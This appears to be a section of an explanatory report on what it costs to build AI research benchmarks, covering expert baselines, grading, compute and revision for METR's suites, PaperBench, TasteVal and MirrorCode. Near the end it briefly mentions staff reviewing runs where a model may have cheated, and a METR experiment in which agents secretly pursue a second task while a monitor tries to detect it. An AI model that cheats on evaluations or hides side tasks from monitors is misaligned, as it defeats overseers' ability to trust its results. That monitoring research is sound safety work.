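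Human graders aren't always a reliable standard either. The two bankers who graded each of Dücker and colleagues' tasks agreed on 92 percent of requirements, and the two people who graded each research plan in *Idea2Plan* agreed on 88 percent. Agreement was much lower in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), where machine learning researchers ranked whole replications using their own judgment. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, agreement averaged 0.30 between pairs of researchers and 0.19 between the AI grader and the researchers. Falck and colleagues had chosen cases on which two AI graders disagreed, so these were probably harder than usual. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the value of a detailed rubric comes from breaking a judgment into questions that experts answer the same way.

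Checking an automated grader still takes a lot of paid human work, which uses up some of the money the grader saves. Falck and colleagues paid £150 each for 117 rankings, or £17,550 before bonuses. Dücker and colleagues used only 24 of the 100 available banking tasks because their budget for human grading did not cover more.

An automated grader can also apply a rubric well and still miss what an expert cares about. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 15 unsolved research problems from scientists, most of whom worked at US national laboratories. The scientists stated in advance what a successful paper must show, and GPT-6 Astra graded 135 AI-written papers against rubrics based on those conditions. The grading took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes per paper.

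The scientists then reviewed some of the papers themselves. The AI grader matched all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had achieved its stated goal. The grader found that every paper in the study fell short of the scientists' conditions, so the agreement is better evidence that it can recognize failure than that it can recognize success.

The grader agreed with the scientists much less on scientific quality and impact. The rubrics covered about three quarters of the scientists' 73 comments on these topics, and the grader agreed with 64 percent of those, so it matched the scientists' view on just under half of all the comments. One scientist complained that the papers did not tell a story or guide the reader through the findings. Lee and colleagues concluded that judging scientific merit still requires experts, so a builder who wants to measure it has to pay them to review every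 submission.

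## Paying human experts for baseline runs

Human baselines show how hard a task is for a person, which a submission's grade does not. A baseline can be a typical completion time, as for most METR tasks, or a score for the AI system to match, as for RE-Bench. Baselines are expensive because evaluators have to pay an expert for a day's work even if the attempt fails, and they need several attempts at each task because people's performance varies so much.

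### Recruiting and supervising the experts

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These hires had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to Kwa and colleagues.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein told Filan that timing random people would not be very useful because they don't do this kind of work. METR wanted people who might plausibly do each task in their jobs. Filan worried that this could hide real differences in difficulty. Solving a simple differential equation may take someone who knows how only a couple of minutes, about as long as multiplying two-digit numbers by hand, but far fewer people can do it at all. Rein replied that METR was trying to leave expertise out of the measurement. Other benchmarks already test rare knowledge, he said,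 and models that do well on them still fail at much more ordinary jobs.

This choice makes recruitment harder because the builders have to find people who already have the expertise each task requires. A suite that covers many research topics needs many kinds of specialists.

For HCAST, people worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating, and threw out runs with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people.

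Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up a network connection. Reading the instructions takes a much smaller share of the time on an eight-hour research task, but people may have more to look up.

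### Whose time counts

Two competent people can take very different times if only one of them knows the project. METR tested this with real problems from one of its own code repositories. The repository's maintainers fixed the problems as part of their normal work, and METR asked outside contractors to fix some of them too. It has times from both groups for four problems:

| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Reviewer's score for the contractor |
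|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.25 meant the fix still needed changes before METR could use it, so the last ratio is probably too low. Kwa and colleagues summarize the difference as 5 to 18 times. That difference is too large to ignore, although four problems are too few for a reliable average and one contractor worked on a slightly different version.

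The AI agents performed roughly as METR would have predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than it would have predicted from the maintainers' times. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project.

Some experts will know the subject of an original research task much better than others, even though the task has no maintainers. A specialist in language-model training would probably need less time for the Scaling Law Experiment than an equally experienced engineer who works on images. Builders who hire specialists may pay more per hour for fewer hours, and they set a higher standard for the AI system.

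### Paying for failed runs

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours. Of these, 249 were for the very short SWAA tasks and account for only a tiny share of the hours. METR's own employees did them, using a web application that could time them precisely.

For the longer tasks, the paper's main text reports 558 baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of them successful, while its HCAST appendix reports 286 successes from about 460 attempts. The roughly 100 additional baselines in the main text are probably RE-Bench runs. People attempting RE-Bench had no target score to reach, so their runs could not count as successes, which would explain why both success counts are the same.

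Neither total gives an exact success rate. Dividing 286 by 558 gives 51 percent, but the 558 includes the RE-Bench runs. Dividing by 460 gives 62 percent, but the 460 seems to include runs that METR excluded for other reasons, for example because the expert used forbidden AI tools or the paper did not use the task.

In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors said that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, not including the bounty for task writers or the computer systems for running baselines. If that money paid for the same 2,529 hours, the rate was about $59 an hour.

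Failed runs make long tasks disproportionately expensive. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others. On average, it takes $1/s$ attempts to get one success, so $1/s - 1$ of them, or $(1-s)/s$, are failures. If a successful run takes $h$ hours and a failed one takes $f$ hours, the expected number of paid hours per success is

$$E = h + \frac{1-s}{s}\,f.$$

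For example, suppose a successful run takes 16 hours, 40 percent of attempts succeed, and people who fail give up after eight hours. Each success then comes with an average of 1.5 failures, which add 12 hours. The total is 28 hours per success, or $2,800 at an assumed $100 an hour.

The table compares this with two shorter tasks, also invented:

| Successful run | Success rate | Failed run | Paid hours per success | Cost at $100 an hour |
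|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 1 hour | 1.25 | $125 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 6 hours | 14 | $1,400 |
| 16 hours | 40% | 8 hours | 28 | $2,800 |

The longest task takes 16 times as long as the shortest but costs more than 22 times as much. If the longest task's success rate fell to 20 percent, each success would take 48 paid hours. Builders also want more than one success per task, since one person may be unusually fast or slow. Three successes at 28 paid hours each would cost $8,400.

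METR generally paid people for up to eight hours per task, which made very long tasks even harder to measure. Hardly anyone could have completed a 16-hour task under that limit. To measure one, METR would have had to offer longer contracts to people willing to spend two days on a problem they might not solve.

The bonuses also gave people a reason to abandon long tasks. Suppose someone struggling with a long task that has a $300 bonus expects to need ten more hours for an even chance of success. The expected bonus for continuing is $15 an hour. A one-hour task with a $50 bonus and an 80 percent chance of success has an expected bonus of $40, so the sensible choice is to give up and take the short task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early.

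### Counting only the successes

METR calculates a task's length from successful runs only, using the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ run times) so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. For runs of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimated that ordinary averages would have increased the task lengths by about 25 percent.

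Leaving out failures can have a much larger effect. The HCAST contributor gave the example of two tasks, one that takes people one to ten hours and another that takes one to 100 hours. If everyone has to stop after eight hours, the successful runs on both tasks will take between one and eight hours, and METR would estimate about the same length for both tasks.

The wage bills for the two tasks would be very different. If times are spread evenly over each range, the average successful run takes 4.5 hours on both tasks. But about 78 percent of people finish the first task within the limit, and only about 7 percent finish the second. Including the time paid for failed runs, each success requires about 6.8 paid hours on the first task and about 110 on the second.

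Survival analysis can use the information in failed runs. Medical researchers use it when a study ends before they know how long every patient will live. In baseline runs, it treats a run that fails after eight hours as evidence that the task would have taken that person more than eight hours.

Suppose that two people finish a task in four and six hours, and three others stop without finishing after eight. METR's method gives a length of 4.9 hours. The simplest survival model assumes that a person who is still working has the same chance of finishing in every hour. It estimates the average completion time by dividing all the hours worked by the number of successes:

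$$\frac{4 + 6 + 8 + 8 + 8}{2} = 17 \text{ hours}.$$

This is the same calculation as the cost per success, with $h = 5$, $s = 0.4$ and $f = 8$. Under this model, a task that requires 17 paid hours per success is also a 17-hour task.

METR had reasons not to use failed attempts in its estimates. Many people failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and such failures do not show that a task is long. Rein added that using the failures well would require more people per task. The 17-hour estimate is probably too high if some of the three gave up for an easier bonus, but 4.9 hours is probably too low. The downward bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues concluded that METR may have underestimated the length of these tasks, and therefore how fast AI systems were improving.

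The failures also affect what counts as human-level performance. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the people using the same method as for AI systems, and it was only about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay them for eight. METR considers this figure artificially low because of the incentives. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that imperfect human success rates are a better standard than requiring AI systems to succeed half the time on longer and longer tasks, which people often fail to do. But if people gave up mainly because of the bonuses, this standard is too easy. To find out, METR would have to pay people enough to keep going, which would make the baselines even more expensive.

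### Giving everyone the same time

RE-Bench fixes each run at eight hours, which avoids the problem of failed runs. Every completed run gives a usable score, and the builders know the cost in advance. Five people would work 40 hours in total, which would cost $4,000 at $100 an hour.

The disadvantage of runs with a fixed time limit is that they don't measure how long the task takes. METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long because that was the limit. The threshold for success is the experts' average score, so it depends on whom METR hired. Many of the experts scored below that average, and if the scores were spread evenly around it, half of them did.

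This design only works for tasks with a range of possible scores. If a program either works or doesn't, the average score is the share of people who succeeded, and timing those people gives more information.

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues also compared scores, but they stopped paying early for most attempts. They recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, using a CV review and a technical test to select them. The team chose four of the 20 papers and collected three independent attempts at each, assigning recruits to the papers those recruits felt most confident about.

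The participants worked part-time. After a week, the team graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue, for up to three more weeks. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, but not the authors' code. They recorded their hours on a timesheet, including time when their experiments ran unattended.

Starace and colleagues do not report what they paid, but a hypothetical example shows how much early stopping can save. Suppose the eight attempts that ended after a week took 15 hours each. One of the continued attempts ended at 24 hours, and suppose the other three ended at 48. At $100 an hour, the total of 288 hours would cost $28,800, compared with $57,600 for running all 12 attempts for 48 hours. The real saving depends on whether participants received full pay for unattended hours.

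On the three papers with 48 hours of work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the team chose the best of three human attempts at each paper but averaged o1's runs. The team also dropped anyone who started slowly, even if that person might eventually have done best.

The length of the baseline mattered even more. At first o1 scored higher than the people, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and they overtook it only after about 24 hours. If the team had stopped everyone after 12 hours to save money, it would have concluded that o1 was better at replicating research.

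### TasteVal's experts

The most detailed recent figures come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a suite of eight original machine learning research tasks that measures how well a person or AI system chooses experiments and learns from the results. The person or system describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everyone, writes the code and executes it on a single H100, a powerful graphics processor. Each run can use up to 40 hours of H100 time and last up to 120 hours in all.

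Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks. The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review of it, which made them more like specialists in that field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they had the same coding agent as the models.

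The experts worked a median of 67 hours and were paid an average of $119 an hour. Each run cost $9,123 on average, including pay, computing and the AI agents that supported it. The 24 runs therefore cost about $219,000 in total, or about $27,000 per task. If the literature reviews were a separate expense, they would have added $11,000 to $46,000 at the same hourly rate.

The builders estimated that designing and implementing a task took an average of 30 hours. At $119 an hour, that labor would cost $3,570 per task, so the human runs cost more than seven times as much.

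For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert's attempt as the baseline. They then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed}}.$$

If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 across the suite (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at an average cost of $282 per run.

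That interval accounts for the choice of tasks and for variation between a model's runs, but not for variation in the expert baseline. The experts' scores varied widely, and with an average of only three experts per task, the best attempt depends a lot on who took part. Ten experts per task would probably have produced a stronger best attempt and a lower multiplier for the model. At $9,123 per run, the 56 extra runs would have cost about $511,000.

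The experts also spent some of their paid time learning how the system worked. An AI monitor checked every experiment description before it reached the coding agent and rejected an average of 5.6 per expert run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary details. The rejection rate fell by 69 percent between the first ten GPU hours and the last ten. Rejected experiments used no GPU time, so they did not directly hurt the experts in the comparison, but the experts had to rewrite them at $119 an hour, and a short practice task might have been cheaper.

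The four suites use human runs in different ways:

| Suite | When a run ends | What becomes the baseline | AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | The person succeeds, gives up or runs out of time | Geometric mean time of successful runs | Restricted |
| RE-Bench | After eight hours | Average score after about eight hours | Allowed |
| PaperBench | After one week, or up to four for the best attempt | Best of three attempts | Allowed |
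| TasteVal | When the computing or time limit runs out | Best of at least two attempts | Coding agent only |

An AI system that beats the average RE-Bench expert has met a lower standard than one that beats the best expert on a TasteVal task. If experts can use AI assistants, the baseline partly measures the assistants available at the time, so repeating it a year later could give a higher score.

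### Tasks that nobody has timed

Builders who can't afford a baseline, or can't get anyone to succeed, have to estimate how long the task takes. METR did this for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks in the original time-horizon paper, using information such as how long the quality-assurance run took and how long people needed for similar tasks.

Estimates of human completion time are most common for the longest tasks, where baselines cost the most. METR had measured human times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its original suite, but only five of the 31 in the January 2026 version. Some or all of those five may be RE-Bench tasks, whose stated length is the time limit. If so, METR had hardly any measured completion times for its longest tasks.

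Measuring the other 26 tasks would have taken 2,184 paid hours and cost about $218,000, if each one resembled the invented 16-hour task and METR wanted three successes per task. That is almost as many hours as all the baselines in the original paper took.

Errors in estimates can also change the overall trend. Kwa and colleagues found an example in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems. Its builders had asked people to estimate how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. When METR's contractors attempted some of the problems, the easiest ones took much longer than estimated.

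This made older models look worse than they were, since they could solve only the easiest problems, so progress seemed faster. With the estimated times, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so the estimates may not explain the whole difference.

METR's own suite could have a similar problem. The bounty may have made the estimated times too long, and the HCAST contributor pointed out that the measured times are probably too short because they leave out failures. The measured tasks are mostly the easier ones, so the two errors together would exaggerate the difference in time between easier and harder tasks and make recent progress look faster than it was.

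METR revised its time estimates for 26 existing tasks in January 2026. It could check its estimates for long tasks by timing a sample, which would cost less than timing them all. If people needed 20 hours for tasks METR had estimated at 12, its other estimates might be low too. Two successes on each of five tasks would take 280 paid hours at the rate in the 16-hour example, or $28,000.

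## Compute, trial runs and revision

Builders pay for some computing once, while they make a task, and evaluators pay for more every time they test a model. The one-time part covers the reference solution, the human runs and trial rollouts by AI agents. The recurring part covers new rollouts and their grading. If construction uses $D$ dollars of computing, and each of $m$ models attempts $T$ tasks $k$ times, at a cost of $c$ for a rollout and $g$ for grading it, the total is

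$$D + mkT(c + g).$$

### Computing during construction

In TasteVal, the computing for human runs seems to have cost much less than the experts' time. An average run cost $9,123. An expert who worked the median number of hours at the average rate would have earned $7,973, which leaves about $1,150 for the graphics processor and the AI agents that supported the work.

Builders also have to find the hardware. Starace and colleagues planned to give PaperBench's human participants an A10, the same GPU the AI agents used. They couldn't get enough A10s, so they supplied a faster A100 for four attempts, though they expected this to make little difference to the scores.

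Trial runs show builders whether agents fail because the research is hard or for an unrelated reason. In early trials on a few PaperBench papers, some agents described a plan without carrying it out, some never read the whole paper, and many quit almost immediately. The PaperBench team rewrote the instructions, but most models still stopped early. The team then built a second version of the agents' supporting software that made them work for the full time and prompted them to take one step at a time.

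The second version raised o1's average score from 13.2 to 24.4 percent but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0 to 16.1 percent. Builders who run trials with only one model may therefore end up tuning the suite to that model. Newer models may be less sensitive to such changes. METR found no significant difference between its own setup and Claude Code or Codex, the coding software that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, according to a correction in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online critique of METR's suite.

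These trials can cost as much as an evaluation. For example, trying four versions of the instructions on five papers would take 20 rollouts. A 12-hour rollout with o1 cost $400 in early 2025, so 20 would cost $8,000.

### The price of testing one model

A single pass through PaperBench's 20 papers with o1 also takes 20 rollouts. Starace and colleagues ran each model three times on every paper, which multiplies the bill:

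| | One paper | 20 papers, once | 20 papers, three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | $400 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Grading | $66 | $1,320 | $3,960 |
| Total | $466 | $9,320 | $27,960 |

The $400 covers only the fees for using o1. Renting the GPU adds little. At an assumed $1 an hour, a 12-hour rollout would cost $12, and 60 would cost $720. The experiments could add much more, because each agent had $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models in case a paper's methods required them.

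OpenAI released a cheaper version of the suite, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. It needs no GPU, grading costs about $10 per paper, and OpenAI expected rollouts to take half as long. Three repetitions would cost about $12,600, less than half the cost of the full suite. But the correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so one explains less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The cheaper version is therefore a much weaker test of whether an agent can replicate a paper.

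Shorter rollouts would also save money. When o1 ran for 36 hours instead of 12, its average score rose only from 24.4 to 26.0 percent. At the same hourly cost, the extra day would add $800 per paper. However, a limit that barely lowers o1's score could cut off a later model that makes good use of the time.

TasteVal (2026) reports an average cost of $282 per run with Claude Opus 5.5, so three repetitions of its eight tasks would cost about $6,800. Benchmarks can divide their costs very differently between construction and use. At $6,800 per model, evaluators could test 32 models on TasteVal before the rollouts cost as much as the $219,000 of expert runs. If PaperBench's rubrics cost $5,000 each, as in the earlier invented example, testing four models like o1 would cost more than writing all 20 rubrics. These figures don't show that rollouts have become cheaper since PaperBench, because the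 two suites' tasks involve different work.

Evaluations take staff time too. METR first sets up access to the model and tries it on a small set of practice tasks, which staff use to choose the supporting software and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then launch six runs of every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total. In theory these finish in a day, but the system often breaks down or a task needs fixing. Staff also check whether the model had a large enough budget, and several people review any run in which it may have cheated. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR gives no dollar figure for it.

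### Research that costs too much to test

Every model tested has to repeat a task's computation, so builders avoid tasks that need a lot of it. RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment reduces the computing needed by limiting the size of the experiments a solver may run. If a GPU performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the largest experiment allowed takes 100 seconds, while a training run at the target size takes about 83 minutes. In eight hours, a solver could complete 288 experiments of the largest allowed size, but only five runs at the target size.

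Larger research projects quickly become unaffordable. If a task needs 64 H100s for a day at $2.50 per GPU hour, one attempt costs $3,840, and three attempts by each of ten models cost $115,200. Human baselines would need the same machines.

PaperBench avoids such costs by keeping to one machine, but its A10 GPU has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with more than about 1.5 billion parameters won't fit without special techniques.

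This leaves out research on coordinating thousands of processors, recovering when some fail during training, and behavior that appears only in large models. It also leaves out much of the judgment involved in committing a large budget to one experiment, since a solver can try again after wasting a 100-second run but a research team often can't after wasting a month on a large cluster.

Companies do a lot of their research on small models before they train a large one, and the Scaling Law Experiment tests that step. A high score on such tasks is therefore good evidence that a system could speed up the early stages of research, but weaker evidence that it could run a whole project at a leading company.

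Builders can sometimes get around the limit by running the expensive experiments once and storing the results. An agent would then get a result immediately on request, which moves the cost from evaluation to construction. This works only if the builders can anticipate which experiments an agent will request, and original research often depends on experiments they didn't expect.

### Repairing a suite in use

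METR's January 2026 update is a rare measure of how much work a task suite needs after publication. Less than a year after releasing its first results, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53, together 40 percent of the suite, to fix faults or correct time estimates. It changed only the time estimate for 13 of the updated tasks, so it removed or redefined 55 tasks, about a third of the suite.

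The share may be higher for long tasks, because the 66 very short SWAA tasks have little in them to go wrong. If none of the changes involved SWAA tasks, METR removed or updated 68 of the other 104 tasks, or 65 percent.

METR does not report how much labor the repairs took. Under modest assumptions of ten hours per task and $100 an hour, fixing and retrying the 40 tasks with new definitions would take 400 hours and cost $40,000.

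The 73 tasks METR added already existed when it published the original paper, but they had not yet passed its checks. A builder may therefore pay for a task long before the task produces any results.

Changing the tasks also means retesting models. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, which would take about 14,000 runs at its usual rate. It left out others because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to their supporting software, or were too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

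The revision raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would account for part of this apparent acceleration.

METR had also replaced the software that runs its evaluations, so it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software to separate the two effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall change, but this check required more rollouts.

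### Building tasks while AI improves

A task can be out of date by the time it is ready. If the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every $d$ days and construction takes $b$ days, the horizon grows by a factor of

$$2^{b/d}$$

before anyone uses the task. METR's updated suite gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow by these factors:

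| Construction time | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 180 days | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 365 days | 6.9 | 17 |

Suppose the best system has a two-hour horizon when construction begins. If construction takes a year, the tasks need to be about 14 to 34 hours long to match the best system at release. Longer tasks usually take longer to build, so the builders have to plan for an even longer horizon.

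METR ran into this problem with MirrorCode, a suite of software engineering tasks that it funded and built with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher said the suite "seems to have been partially saturated while it was being developed". It had also turned out less representative of METR's existing tasks than the team had hoped.

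In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. It can run the original, read the documentation and study examples of correct output. According to Epoch AI, the new program must match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of them hidden.

This design avoids much of the work of building an original research task, because the existing program proves that the task is possible and supplies the correct answers for scoring. But the 25 programs are open source, so models have probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they had apparently memorized. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. Epoch AI does not say on the project page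 how long the suite took to build.

When the full suite was released in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), leaving room for later models to improve. GPT-5.5 reached 44 percent, and Epoch AI thought that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent, as The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported. Every model could rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest. Because the tasks covered a wide range of difficulty, the suite could still be useful without the easy ones, and Epoch AI's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs.

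Testing models on the remaining tasks is expensive. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, and failed only one of 2,001 tests. One run on a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard uses 30 tasks with three attempts at each, so testing one model would cost about $23,000 if every attempt cost as much as the gotree run, or $234,000 if each cost as much as the 19-day run. Each attempt now has a limit of seven days.

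Builders can't count on newer models to reduce these bills. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, but GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

Human runs would still cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, one successful attempt would cost between $8,000 and $68,000. The wide range also reflects how uncertain the length of such tasks is when nobody has timed them.

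The METR researcher was replying to a critic who had asked why METR, which has the money, didn't simply add more long tasks. The researcher said money was only part of the difficulty. A larger budget lets builders work on many tasks at once, but each task still has to go through its stages mostly in order. Another commenter expected tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time as they get longer, until time horizons in their original form are no longer worth maintaining.

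A task that the best models can solve may still be useful for another purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on HCAST tasks while also pursuing a second task, and another model tried to detect the second task from their actions. METR reused the HCAST tasks and had to build only the second tasks.

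## What a whole suite costs

Builders pay some of a suite's costs once and others again for every task. If $F$ is the cost of everything the tasks share and $N$ is the number of tasks, then

$$\text{total} = F + N(d + g + kb + c + r).$$

Within the brackets, $d$ is the cost of designing one task and writing its reference solution, $g$ is the cost of building its grading, $c$ is the cost of computing during development, and $r$ is the cost of later revision. The builders want $k$ successful human baselines per task. Each baseline costs $b$, including pay for people who tried and failed. The formula excludes the cost of testing AI systems on the finished suite.

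The shared cost $F$ covers the software that runs the agents, the recruitment of experts, and management. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, wrote for METR that builders have to balance realism and variety against the fixed cost of implementing tasks and the variable cost of running them. Kwa added that Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, had made this easier.

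### A budget for 20 tasks

Suppose that a team builds 20 original machine learning tasks that each take an expert eight hours, and that all labor costs $100 an hour. The table gives a cheap and an expensive version of the project, both with illustrative assumptions:

| Item | Cheap version | Expensive version | Cheap total | Expensive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure ($F$) | 200 hours | 1,500 hours | $20,000 | $150,000 |
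| Design and reference solution ($d$) | 30 hours per task | 120 hours per task | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Grading ($g$) | 10 hours on a scoring function | 50 hours on a rubric | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Human baselines ($kb$) | 2 successes at $1,000 each | 5 successes at $2,400 each | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Development computing ($c$) | $500 per task | $4,000 per task | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Revision ($r$) | 10 hours per task | 40 hours per task | $20,000 | $80,000 |
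| Total | | | $170,000 | $890,000 |

Some of these assumptions follow figures from real suites. TasteVal estimates that a task takes 30 hours to design and implement, and OpenAI's rubrics took many tens of hours each. METR's bounty rate would have paid $2,400 for an eight-hour task, slightly less than the low figure for design. The $1,000 baseline assumes that 80 percent of attempts succeed and that everyone works the full eight hours, so each success takes ten paid hours. If one attempt in three succeeds, each success takes 24 paid hours.

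The average task costs $8,500 in the cheap version and $44,500 in the expensive one. Design and the reference solution together are the largest expense in the cheap version and are tied for largest with the baselines in the expensive one. Skipping the baselines would save only about a quarter of the cost in either version.

A larger suite spreads the shared cost over more tasks. In the expensive version, that cost is $150,000, which adds $7,500 per task in a suite of 20 but would add only $1,500 per task in a suite of 100. The other costs per task would fall little, because every new task needs its own solution, grading and human attempts.

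### Longer tasks

Baselines take over the budget as tasks get longer. Suppose that design takes 40 hours plus two hours for every hour of the task's length $h$, because the builders solve the task more thoroughly than a test-taker would. Suppose also that the team wants three successful baselines, 40 percent of attempts succeed, and a failed attempt lasts half as long as a successful one. Each success then comes with 1.5 failures, so the paid hours are

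$$\text{design} = 40 + 2h, \qquad \text{baselines} = 3\left(h + 1.5 \times \frac{h}{2}\right) = 5.25h.$$

The two are equal when $h$ is about 12 hours. Beyond that length the baselines cost more, and the gap widens with every extra hour. It widens faster if fewer people succeed at longer tasks, as in this table, which keeps the same design formula and the $100 rate:

| Task length | Attempts that succeed | Length of a failed attempt | Design and reference solution | Three successful baselines |
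|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 6 hours | $5,600 | $4,200 |
| 16 hours | 40% | 8 hours | $7,200 | $8,400 |
| 40 hours | 30% | 20 hours | $12,000 | $26,000 |
| 160 hours | 20% | 80 hours | $36,000 | $144,000 |

If each task were 160 hours long, the baselines for 20 tasks would cost almost $2.9 million. The cost of grading may grow more slowly with task length, since a scoring function that checks only the final result can be just as short for a long task, though a rubric usually gets longer with the work it covers.

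Cheaper labor would lower the cost only to a limited extent. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At $50 an hour, a 160-hour baseline would cost $8,000 if the first person succeeded, or $24,000 per success at the success rate in the table. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced people, because many would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on one task.

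TasteVal fits this pattern. If design labor is priced at the experts' hourly rate, its eight tasks cost about $248,000, mostly for human runs. That is more than the total cost of the cheap version of the 20-task suite, before any spending on infrastructure or revision.

### What academic builders disclose

One of the few published figures for construction time comes from *InnovatorBench* (2025), a suite of 20 tasks in language-model research. Thirteen annotators built the tasks from published papers, and each task took three days to two weeks. If those were full eight-hour working days, a task took 24 to 80 hours, or $2,400 to $8,000 at $100 an hour. The whole suite would have cost $48,000 to $160,000 in annotators' labor.

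That covers the working files and the evaluation code, which correspond to $d$ and $g$ in the formula. The 20-task budget allows 40 to 170 hours for the same two items, so the annotators were relatively quick. It helped that they started from a paper that already contained a problem and a solution, although they still had to reproduce its results to get a reference score. Two of the suite's authors then spent more time putting the tasks into a common format. Even the best model couldn't generate and save training data correctly in the first version, so the team added scripts to make some of the tasks easier.

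*ProfBench* (2025) gives a comparable figure from outside machine learning. Its 80 tasks require multi-page reports that a professional might ask a junior colleague to help with. The 38 experts who wrote the tasks spent around 10 to 20 hours on each, including writing 15 to 60 grading criteria and judging some responses. At $100 an hour, that comes to $1,000 to $2,000 per task. Reviewers, whose time would cost extra, checked every stage and flagged 41 percent of the criteria as needing improvement. The tasks involve only text, so nobody had to set up code, data or graphics processors.

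Some builders describe the work without giving the hours. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 12 tasks in which an agent has to extend a published study. For each one, an expert with at least a PhD student's training first checked that the original code reproduced the paper's main results. The expert then programmed the extension, which at least one other author checked, and wrote the instructions, which several authors revised over multiple rounds. If the results varied from run to run, the team ran the expert's solution five times and accepted any answer within two standard deviations of the average.

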